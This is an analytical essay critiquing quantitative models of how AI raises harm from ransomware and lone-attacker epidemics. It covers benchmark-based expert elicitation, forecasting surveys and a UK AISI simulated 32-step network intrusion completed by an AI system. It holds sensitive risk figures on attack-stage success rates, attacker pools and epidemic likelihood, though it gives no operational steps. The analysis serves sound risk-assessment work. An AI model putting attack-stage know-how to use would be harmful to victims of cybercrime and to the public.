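The modellers estimate attempts per actor in three ways. An average attack takes one person about five days, and six members of the group do this work, so the group could manage six attacks a week. The modellers halve this for lost time, which gives about 150 a year. They also estimate 350 a year from figures on known victims, and calculate that the group would need 400 a year to win one ransom a month. They choose 200, giving most weight to the staffing estimate.

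The two higher figures assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the model ends up with 6.4%. At that rate they become roughly 550 and 625, both above the top of the stated range. The model also doesn't match the record of LockBit, which had more than 2,500 victims in four years, or about three a year per affiliate. In the model, each group has 13 a year. Murray and colleagues define an affiliate as a whole group but read the LockBit data as successes per person. If an affiliate is a group, 13 is about four times too high, but if it is one person, the data imply about 30 per group, and 13 is less than half what it should be.

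The estimate of harm per successful attack rests on better evidence. Sophos found that recovery cost firms with 100 to 250 employees an average of $638,000 in 2025. It also found that firms in this revenue range typically paid a ransom of $106,000, which the modellers take to be a median. They multiply it by about five, the ratio of the mean ransom demand to the median demand in an earlier survey, to get a mean payment of $550,000. They use the mean because a few very large ransoms raise expected harm in a way the median doesn't reflect. But Sophos asked about each firm's most serious attack, so both the recovery and ransom figures may be too high for an ordinary attack.

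The model's ransom estimate is broadly in line with outside data. In the model, the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all the roughly 3,000 people the modellers believe work as affiliates earned as much per head, ransoms worldwide would total $600 million, compared with the $813 million that Chainalysis counted for 2024. But ransoms are only a fifth of the harm in the model, and this comparison is no check on the recovery costs that make up the rest.

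### How the experts turned test scores into uplift

There are no records of how a given AI system changes these factors, so the modellers base their estimates on test tasks. They ask experts to assume that a particular task is the hardest one an AI can solve more than nine times in ten, and to estimate each factor for attackers who have full use of that AI. Repeating the question with harder tasks gives a curve relating test performance to the factor's value.

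The tasks come from two sets, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the modellers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which researchers had received rewards. It has no comparable measure of difficulty, so the modellers had a language model rank the tasks in several ways, merged the rankings and asked an expert to check part of the result.

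Murray and colleagues link each factor to one of the two sets. They use BountyBench for the number of actors, the attempts per actor, initial access, execution and privilege escalation, and Cybench for lateral movement, impact, the chance of payment, the size of the ransom and the recovery cost. Some of these links are weak. For example, an AI's skill at solving puzzles is little evidence of its skill at negotiating a ransom. They concede that neither set is ideal for this purpose.

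Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, covering five tasks for each of ten factors. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. After the first round, superforecasters led an online discussion of the experts' reasons, and the experts then made all their estimates again on their own.

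To save time, the modellers didn't ask about stages with a baseline of 85% or more. Discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration therefore stay fixed however capable the AI becomes. Their probabilities multiply to 59%, so the overall probability of success can't exceed 59% even if AI makes every other stage certain to succeed.

In the discussion, some experts thought AI would bring in few new groups, because the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is winning a criminal service's trust (LockBit asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin). Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code. AI could save much of the time spent on technical work, but a group that attacked far more often might attract the police. Several experts argued that ransoms depend more on company policy and the victim's finances than on the attacker's skill. Others thought AI could find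 more damaging data to threaten victims with.

Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same value for every task, regardless of difficulty. Experts should also give wider ranges when their estimates are further from the group average, to allow for the disagreement, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

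To place real AI systems on the scale, the modellers added up the difficulty ranks of the tasks a system had solved. The best BountyBench result they had in late 2025 was five solved tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, counting from the easiest. Those ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the modellers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and no others. An AI that can exploit a few difficult flaws but misses many easy ones may be useful to criminals in quite a different way from one that can exploit only easy flaws.

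The researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human team up to 45 minutes. Within that limit, the hardest task the human experts had assessed took only 11 minutes, so the estimates for "current" AI describe a weaker system than the one that existed.

### The estimates with AI

Murray and colleagues publish the human panel's totals only as charts, but they give full figures for the "simulated experts", a language model role-playing experts. The table shows the simulated experts' most likely values, with 90% intervals in brackets. "All tasks solved" means that AI can solve even the hardest tasks chosen from both sets.

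| Factor | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per actor | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Execution | 50% | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Impact | 80% | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
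| Victim pays | 30% | 34% (12–63%) | 30% (12–62%) |
| Ransom when paid | $550,000 | $627,000 ($192,000–$1.1 million) | $625,000 ($223,000–$1.3 million) |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 ($279,000–$1.8 million) | $761,000 ($381,000–$1.5 million) |

Multiplying these most likely values, with the other stages fixed, gives expected harm a little over twice the baseline with late-2025 AI and a little over five times the baseline once AI solves all the tasks. Most of the fivefold rise comes from the success probability, which roughly doubles, and the number of actors, which rises by about 80%. Attempts per actor rise by a quarter and harm per success by about a sixth. The success probability rises because of small gains at several stages, the largest at initial access.

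In the full simulation, the 90% interval for yearly harm with late-2025 AI runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, with a peak at $103 million. With all tasks solved, it runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion, with a peak at $196 million. The $102 million baseline is a simple product of best guesses, and the peak of a lopsided distribution usually lies well below such a product. The similarity between the baseline and the $103 million peak therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect.

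AI systems have since saturated Cybench, meaning they solve nearly all of its tasks. Murray and colleagues require a test to be unsaturated, because a test that every leading system passes can't show which system is stronger. In the simulated experts' estimates, moving the Cybench factors from their late-2025 values to their final ones adds only about 7% to expected harm. Any further gains in AI's hacking skill would add nothing through those factors. The model would need harder tests to stay current, and the experts would need to make new estimates for each one.

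### Human and simulated experts

For the same scenario, the human panel estimated a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large, and their estimate had a heavier tail. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors or the size of the damage, were as much as 70% lower.

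Errors in quantities matter more than errors in probabilities because quantities aren't capped at 100%. If a stage already succeeds 80% of the time, its success rate can rise by at most a quarter, while the number of attackers could grow tenfold. Errors in quantities also multiply, so if the simulated values for actors, attempts and harm were each 70% too low, their product would be 2.7% of the correct one.

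Murray and colleagues used simulated experts to estimate uplift in the other eight scenarios because human panels are slow and costly. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for simulation on the grounds that language models have learned from a large technical literature and can cheaply produce thousands of estimates that others can repeat and inspect. In earlier tests by Murray and colleagues, simulated experts agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. This gives the method some support, but it also implies that the two human groups differed from each other.

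Some of the simulated results look wrong. For certain factors, the simulated experts expected less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told it could also solve all the easier ones. Late-2025 AI raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. It lowered expected harm in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead or slow down the attackers in these cases, but Murray and colleagues also attribute part of the fall to the width of the ranges.

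Their formula for the mean of a quantity shows how this happens. With a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, the mean is:

(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $1 million but could be anything from zero to $14 million, with a mean of $3 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at $1 million but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the mean drops to $1 million. Expected harm then falls by two-thirds, although nobody has suggested that AI makes attacks less damaging.

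Eight of the nine results depend on a method that gave much lower totals than the human estimates in the one scenario where a comparison was possible. The human estimates aren't necessarily closer to the truth, since no one has checked either panel against later losses. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Narrow questions or one total?

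Critics of this approach would skip the chain and ask experts directly how much damage a given AI system will cause each year. They think an expert estimating the total can allow for everything that might affect it, including forces that no single factor captures. The Forecasting Research Institute's biology study did something similar for the probability of an epidemic. Its median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain capabilities.

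The most important of these forces are the responses of attackers and defenders. Suppose AI doubles the success probability in the ransomware model and nothing else changes. Expected harm would double, and each group's ransom income would rise from about $2 million a year to $4 million, which would attract new groups. If the number of groups grew by half, expected harm would be three times the baseline. Firms would also respond to their larger losses by spending more on security. If this brought the success probability back to its old level while the new groups stayed, expected harm would be 1.5 times the baseline.

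Murray and colleagues leave this link between success and the number of attackers out of their model. Experts may allow for some of it when they estimate the number of actors, but nothing ensures that their estimates for different factors are consistent. The defences in the model don't improve, which Murray and colleagues justify by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may hold for a year or two, but it is a poor assumption for longer forecasts.

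The modellers' main reply is that narrow questions are easier to answer. An expert who has seen many break-ins can usefully estimate how often intruders reach a firm's backups, but may struggle to estimate worldwide damage in dollars. Experts who give a total may also have different attacks in mind, which makes it hard to tell whether they disagree about the facts or have interpreted the question differently. A chain also shows where the harm comes from, so it is more useful than a single total to a firm deciding between better backups and faster patching.

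Critics can reasonably reply that if experts agree on every narrow question but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the answers fit together. The chain hides that disagreement because the modellers alone chose its structure. Multiplication can also turn a slight bias into a large one. If experts underestimate each of the nine uncertain stages by 10%, perhaps because they forget that only capable attackers get that far, the product is 61% too low.

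Cybersecurity has plenty of data, but most of it describes outcomes, such as victims, ransoms and repair bills, and little of it covers the separate stages of an attack. This year's total is a useful starting point for estimating next year's because it already reflects how criminals and firms have responded to each other so far. There is no such starting point for estimating the success rate for lateral movement. The abundance of data therefore helps the critics more than the modellers in predicting the total. The chain is still the better tool for deciding which defences to improve, as long as its stage probabilities are roughly in the right proportion. The two methods could also check each other, since a large gap between a direct estimate and the product of the stage probabilities would suggest that the chain had left something out.

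Even a long record of outcomes can't show how people will respond to a new capability. Although AI has contributed little, ransomware has changed so quickly that a model built on data from any one year between 2022 and 2024 would soon have been out of date. In 2022, attackers spent an average of 4.5 days inside a network before striking. In 2023, the average was less than a day, probably because defenders had become better at noticing intruders. By one count, the number of active ransomware groups rose from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024, despite the police action against LockBit.

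Murray and colleagues make a testable prediction. Once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, they expect each group to carry out many more attacks that combine encryption with data theft, enough for companies that track cybercriminals to notice. The simulated experts predicted that attempts per group would rise by a quarter, which would be hard to detect because the number of groups alone grew by 40% in one year. A much larger rise would be visible, but AI, criminal methods and defences would all have changed in the meantime, so nobody could tell from the number of attacks how much of the rise was due to AI.

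## A model of a lone attacker starting an epidemic

Righetti's model starts with the people who might be able to carry out an epidemic attack, because there are no past victims to start from, as there are for ransomware. Righetti estimates a chance of about 0.15% a year, or roughly 1 in 670, that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. This rises to about 1.0% if AI becomes good enough to coach science graduates through the laboratory work and the planning. Righetti grades the evidence as weak for three of the model's six factors, including the share of people who would try, and most of the estimated increase depends on that share.

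### Six factors and the evidence for them

A "lone attacker" here is an individual or a very small group, and an epidemic means at least 10,000 deaths. The chain is:

number of people × laboratory success × operational success × share who try each year × chance of an epidemic × deaths = expected deaths per year

Multiplying the number of people by the share who try gives the number of attempts per year. The laboratory, operational and epidemic factors make up the probability of success, and deaths are the harm per success. Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. Each group includes only people who could afford an attempt.

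| Factor (90% interval) | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) | Degree and wealth statistics | High |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) | Expert surveys, error rates in other skilled work | Low |
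| Operational success | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) | Past plots and other crimes | Medium |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) | Past plots, other violence, extremist beliefs, a survey | Low |
| Chance of an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | same | same | Private talks with experts | Low |
| Deaths | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | same | same | Natural pandemics | High |

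The grades describe how much evidence exists, not how precise the estimate is. The estimate of deaths gets a high grade because there is plenty of data on natural pandemics, even though the top of its range is a hundred times the bottom. The chance of an epidemic gets a low grade, so it is a warning sign that the top of its range is only four times the bottom.

Estimating even the best-documented factor takes some judgment. About 2,600 people a year earn a relevant PhD in the United States. Righetti counts 16 years' worth of them, allowing for growth in the field and for skills that go out of date. He then assumes that 60% have enough money and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. This gives about 87,000 people, which he raises to 150,000 after a comparison with private sources.

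Laboratory success is the chance that someone could build a known virus in a working laboratory, with no risk of arrest. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed sharply. Some thought even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most beginners could manage with online resources. An earlier panel of 12 experts estimated the chance at 55% to 75% for highly skilled people and 0% to 5% for novices. A larger survey implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates. Estimates based on error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, were 13% and 0.02%, but Righetti uses these only as a rough check.

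The chance of success depends heavily on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes that half of them drop out each time the effort doubles, so about a third of those who put in one month would last for three, and 8% would last for a year. For science graduates, the median survey estimate of the chance of success was 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. On these figures, those who keep trying for six months or more account for 85% of the graduates' successes. Modest help from AI would therefore make little difference to most beginners, who would give up before it could lead to success.

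Operational success means avoiding everything outside the laboratory that could stop an attacker, such as detection by the police. Righetti compares it with success in other crimes. Of 32 known plots against US presidents since the Second World War, 2 injured their target (6%), whereas 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded (78%). A database of terrorist plots gives a success rate of about 20%, although that figure probably measures something else, as explained earlier. These comparisons suggest a success rate of around 20% for an ordinary novice. Righetti adjusts this upwards because people who have passed the laboratory stage are likely to be unusually capable. One reviewer objected that someone who is good at science may be terrible at avoiding attention.

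Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that a known virus could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a virus, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which appears in the model as "about 20%". Righetti withholds the details for security reasons, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the number.

### How many people would try?

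Righetti counts someone as trying to start an epidemic if they put at least a month of effort into it. Almost all the experts interviewed agreed that such attempts are exceptionally rare. Most terrorists want attention or political change more than the largest possible death toll, and an epidemic could kill their own side. Guns and explosives are also far easier to use. But a few ideologies do welcome mass death, and a person acting alone has fewer allies to avoid harming. Righetti uses four kinds of evidence to estimate the rate of attempts in light of these arguments.

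The first estimate comes from recorded plots. Since 1993, 13 individuals in the terrorism database have pursued a biological agent other than a toxin. If half had science degrees, that makes 6.5 cases among about 21 million people over 30 years, or 0.01 per million people per year. Few of the 13 wanted to start an epidemic, but other cases probably went unrecorded, and Righetti assumes that these errors roughly cancel.

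Righetti uses plots to assassinate US presidents, another rare and extreme crime, as a comparison. The main chapter gives their frequency as 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, but the appendix gives one per 400 million. The appendix is right, because an average of 175 million adults over almost 80 years makes about 14 billion person-years, or about 430 million for each of the 32 plots. The rate is therefore about 0.0025 per million, and the chapter's figure is about thirty times too high.

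A third estimate, by Righetti, starts from people's beliefs. Righetti uses the size of online communities to estimate that about 330,000 Americans hold views that could justify causing an epidemic if taken to an extreme, and that 27,000 take them that far. Among other kinds of extremists, between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 600,000 act violently each year. If the 27,000 acted violently at similar rates, and 10% to 50% of their acts were attempts to start an epidemic, there would be about 0.1 attempts a year in the United States, or 0.0005 per million people. Righetti treats this as a lower bound because it leaves out attackers without an ideology.

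Finally, a survey asked experts and superforecasters directly how likely a person is to work on an epidemic weapon in a given year. Their typical answer was 1 in 10 million for non-experts and 1 in 100,000 for experts such as biology PhDs. Two people answered 1 in 1,000, which would mean that 150 of the world's 150,000 biology PhDs work on such a weapon every year. Righetti treats the survey as an upper bound and suspects that some respondents misread the question.

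| Basis for the estimate | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Extremist beliefs | 0.0005 (0.00003–0.008) |
| Plots against US presidents, corrected | 0.0025 |
| Recorded biological plots | 0.01 |
| Survey, non-experts | 0.1 (0.01–10) |
| Righetti's overall estimate in the appendix | 0.001 (0.0002–0.02) |
| Righetti's estimate for science graduates in the model | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) |

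The central estimates from the four methods differ by a factor of 200. The gap between the last two rows is more worrying, because both estimates come from the same author and much the same evidence. They differ by a factor of 30, and each lies outside the other's 90% interval, so at least one of those intervals must be too narrow. Righetti doesn't explain the difference. The mistaken assassination figure may have contributed, since it is the only one of the three reference-class estimates above 0.03.

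If the chosen rates hold for everyone in each group, they also imply that biology PhDs make one attempt every 22 years, science graduates make 0.6 a year, and everyone else makes 2 a year. That is about 26 attempts per decade worldwide. The database has recorded about four individuals per decade who pursued any biological agent other than a toxin, whatever their aim. Some plots go unrecorded, as the earlier section on attack records explained, but the model's rates can be right only if most attempts did.

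### Multiplying the central values

The report's summary table gives one central value per factor for each group. For biology PhDs the yearly chance of causing an epidemic is:

150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million × 20% ≈ 0.12%

The same calculation for the other groups, before and after the assumed help from AI, gives:

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
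| People able to do it, baseline | 20,000 | 66,000 | 66,000 | 152,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.17% |
| People able to do it, with AI | 40,000 | 726,000 | 660,000 | 1.4 million |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, with AI | 0.24% | 0.87% | 0.26% | 1.4% |

These totals are higher than the published 0.15% and 1.0%, partly because the summary table doesn't quite match the chapter. Operational success for the two larger groups is 33% in the summary table but 26% in the chapter's table (the chapter's text mentions 50%). Laboratory success among people without science degrees is 0.1% in the summary table but 0.05% in the chapter. The chapter's values multiply to about 0.15%, and the values in its AI scenario to 1.1%.

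The summary table also mislabels the operational row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". These are success rates, since the chapter multiplies 33,000 PhDs who pass the laboratory stage by 65% to get about 22,000 who could complete an attack. A reader who followed the label would use 33% for PhDs and 67% for the others. The baseline would still be 0.17%, so the mistake wouldn't show in the total, but PhDs would account for about a third of it instead of 70%. The same misreading would put the yearly chance with AI at 2.4%.

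Even with consistent inputs, multiplying the central values wouldn't reproduce the published results exactly. The published results are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation, while some of the central values are closer to averages, which are higher than medians when a distribution has a long upper tail. For example, multiplying 22,000 capable PhDs by 0.3 per million gives 0.66% a year, but the published chance of an attack by a PhD is 0.35%. The interval for the 22,000 runs from 2,000 to 66,000, and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 11,500, which does give 0.35%.

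Adding the groups has the opposite effect. The published medians for an attack are 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for science graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. They add up to 0.5%, but the published median for all three combined is 1%. A very high draw in any one group raises the sum a lot, and draws can't go below zero to cancel it out, so the median of the sum is higher than the sum of the medians. The product of the chapter's central values is close to the published 0.15% partly because these two effects offset each other.

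The published death tolls are medians too. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths works out to 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports a median of 2,000, with an interval from 146 to 35,000. If the results are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, their average is about four times the median, or 8,000 deaths a year. The average is the right figure to compare with expected harm from other causes.

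### What AI help changes

Righetti's main AI scenario has two conditions. In a randomised trial, AI must raise the share of science graduates who can build a virus in three months by 10 percentage points. It must also help them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists scores at 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

Righetti then raises laboratory success from 1% to 11% for science graduates, from 20% to 40% for PhDs, and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. Righetti also doubles the rate of attempts in the two larger groups, reasoning that more people will try if they expect to succeed. Operational success stays the same. Better planning should raise it, but the people who pass the laboratory stage will be less exceptional than before, and Righetti assumes that the two effects cancel.

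With these changes, most of the risk comes from science graduates instead of biology PhDs. The PhDs' share of the chance of an epidemic falls from 70% at baseline to 18% with AI, while the graduates' share rises from 23% to 63%. Science graduates outnumber biology PhDs by more than a hundred to one, and their baseline contribution is small only because their laboratory success rate is low.

This result depends heavily on how often people attempt an attack. If the two larger groups try at the appendix's rate of 0.001 per million, and AI still doubles that rate, the baseline falls only slightly, from 0.17% to 0.12%, but the chance with AI falls from 1.4% to 0.3%. PhDs would then remain the main source of risk, and AI would multiply the total by about 2.4 instead of 8. With the model's own rates but without the assumed doubling of attempts, the chance with AI would be 0.8% instead of 1.4%.

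The jump to 11% also looks too large. The trial would measure people who work for three months, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of those who start would last that long. If 11% of that third succeeded, the rate for everyone who tried would be 3.5%. It would be somewhat higher in practice, because people who carried on longer would do better. At 3.5%, the yearly chance with AI would be about 0.8%, even with the doubled rate of attempts.

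Righetti also tested how the two factors interact. Raising only laboratory success among science graduates, to 10%, keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their rate of attempts, to one per million, keeps expected deaths below 33,000. Doing both takes the figure above 100,000. An analyst who studies only capability could therefore miss most of the danger, but motive is the factor Righetti expects further research to clarify least.

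### Eleven reviewers

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti deliberately chose experts with differing published views, and paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400. The reviewers read a draft that explained the reasoning, then gave their own range for every factor. After seeing the overall estimate their ranges implied, they could give a different one. They then saw a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own.

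Their median estimate of the yearly chance was 0.1% at baseline (0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with AI (0.1% to 3.3%). Their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, while Righetti's rose from 2,000 to 14,000. The experts alone thought AI would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, while the model's figure rose from 89,000 to 981,000.

Individual reviewers were much further apart than these medians suggest. For some factors, two reviewers' 90% intervals didn't overlap. Three reviewers declined to raise the rate of attempts in the AI scenario, one because doing so seemed too speculative. Another reviewer worried that the method would compound any errors and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

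### Asking for the total directly

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the larger survey mentioned earlier, which asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the total risk directly instead of estimating each step in the chain. The median expert estimated 0.3% for 2028, and 1.5% under several of the 13 AI scenarios, including one in which AI matched the best of five teams of specialists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

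According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 78% of the experts had a doctorate and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They estimated that the yearly risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to build a virus in the laboratory. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

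Righetti notes that the model's 0.15% is close to the survey's 0.3%, and suggests that the survey's figure may be higher because it includes laboratory accidents. The survey also covers organised groups and governments, which should raise its figure further, but its threshold is 100,000 deaths rather than the model's 10,000, which should lower it. Nobody knows how far these differences offset each other, so the two numbers could be close by coincidence.

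The two estimates aren't fully independent either. Righetti co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's study and used its survey answers to estimate several factors, including laboratory success. The five superforecasters who reviewed the model had also taken part in that survey. However, Righetti reports not having seen the 0.3% figure before arriving at 0.15%.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a 2026 follow-up by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports how 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists answered a similar question. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, this time for an outbreak that causes either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. A quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower and a quarter were 1% or higher, so even the middle half spans a factor of 200.

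That second 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the earlier survey. Most of the original participants didn't expect AI to match the best virology team on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The median expert's conditional forecast put the 2028 risk at about 1.5% in that case, yet a new panel questioned later in 2025 still put it at 0.3%. The new panel may have held different views or expected safeguards to limit the risk. The result also suggests that people overestimate how much a given test score will change their minds.

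Laboratory skill also raises the risk less in forecasters' estimates than in Righetti's model. In the model, a gain of 10 percentage points in a trial multiplies the risk by seven. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a gain of 20 points. The panel's median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The hypothetical trial covered three basic tasks over eight weeks, which is easier than building a whole virus, so a smaller increase is reasonable. Still, most of the panel thought success at those tasks would correlate closely with success at building a virus.

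### Forecasts that no outcome can score

The various medians all fall between 0.1% and 0.3%. The agreement with the eleven reviewers is the weakest evidence for this range, because they had read the model first and its numbers may have influenced them, as in the review of the ransomware baseline. Righetti acknowledges this drawback of giving them more information. Showing half of the reviewers a draft with different numbers would have measured the effect. If the two halves had still agreed, their agreement would have been much stronger evidence.

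Comparing forecasts with outcomes, the usual way to test a forecaster, hardly works for an epidemic started by a lone attacker. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If no such epidemic occurs in 2028, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. Both scores are almost perfect, although one forecast is ten times the other, and the difference between them is tiny compared with the variation in scores on ordinary questions about elections or prices. If an epidemic did occur, both forecasts would score close to 1, the worst possible result, and a single case would be little evidence of which forecaster had been better calibrated.

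Superforecasters' good record on ordinary questions is some evidence that they can estimate the probability of rare events, but that record comes from events that happen often enough to test their forecasts. Someone who can reliably tell a 20% chance from a 40% chance may be unable to tell 0.1% from 1%.

A partial remedy is to score forecasts of the parts that people can observe. Parry and colleagues could do this because their panel predicted the results of a laboratory trial of novices with and without AI systems from mid-2025. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, with forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%, though with groups this small the ranking could partly be luck.

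Once the forecasters knew the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the overall risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Predicting the trial well doesn't necessarily make their risk estimates more reliable, because the trial tested only their judgment of laboratory skill in one year. Someone can be right about that and badly wrong about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

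These checks also showed that AI matched specialists on a written test years earlier than forecasters expected, but helped beginners in the lab less than they expected. AI has improved greatly since mid-2025, so the trial's results can't be used to judge current systems. The trial does show that a high test score doesn't guarantee practical help. This matters because forecasters in the 2025 survey had tied their largest increases in risk to abilities such as scoring well on the test.

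### The case that the evidence is too thin

Some researchers doubt that anyone should put numbers on this risk yet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published research and found much of it speculative or methodologically weak. It listed four studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks, three of which involved the same contractor. One of the four had only 9 to 12 participants and no comparison group using the internet. Two others found no statistically significant benefit, and the last reported a "minor uplift" without enough detail to judge whether it was significant.

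Peppin and colleagues' deeper objection is that they knew of no empirical study linking better access to information with the later stages of an attack. An attacker also needs materials, training and a laboratory, which a better plan doesn't supply. They therefore call for analysis of the whole chain from information to harm, instead of more tests of what AI systems know.

Their conclusion that current AI poses no immediate risk is out of date, because the studies they reviewed used systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now far behind. The complaint about missing links has held up better. Righetti's model covers every stage from motive to deaths, as they ask, but it relies on judgment to link the stages. A sceptic could fairly say that it shows where evidence is missing without supplying any.

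The usual reply is that AI companies have to decide now whether to release a system and with what safeguards, so if they decline to estimate the risk, their decision still relies on an unstated estimate. I think this is correct but incomplete. A company that releases a model without safeguards is acting as if the risk were small.

 

That reply doesn't justify using the figures to decide whether a system crosses a fixed threshold. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year at $8.75 million each, about $100 billion in total, and concludes that the AI scenario would count as severe harm under OpenAI's safety framework. With the appendix's rate of attempts, the extra risk is about a seventh as large, which would reduce the total to roughly $15 billion. The conclusion could therefore depend on which of two guesses about motive the analyst uses.

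The three weak factors also differ in how far research could improve them. Laboratory trials can measure how often beginners succeed. Better evidence on intent would probably have to come from security agencies, which may know of plots that never became public. Nobody can safely test whether a virus would start an epidemic.

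## Testing the chance of success in cyber ranges and laboratories

Researchers can replace some guesses about the chance of success with experiments, more so for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. In April 2026 an AI system completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network for the first time, and by July the best result was 8 completions in 10 attempts. In the closest biological equivalent, 153 beginners tried a set of harmless laboratory tasks in 2025, and those with AI were no more likely to finish than those with only the internet. Neither result can go straight into a factor chain, because nobody defended the simulated network and the laboratory tasks were only part of what an attacker would have to do.

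### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures hacking ability on a cyber range called "The Last Ones" (Folkerts et al., 2026). The range imitates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The AI starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the AI must find weak points, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which let evaluators see how far a failed attempt got.

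Each step on a cyber range depends on the ones before it, whereas puzzle sets such as Cybench test single skills. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range. The AI may use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one such attempt at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

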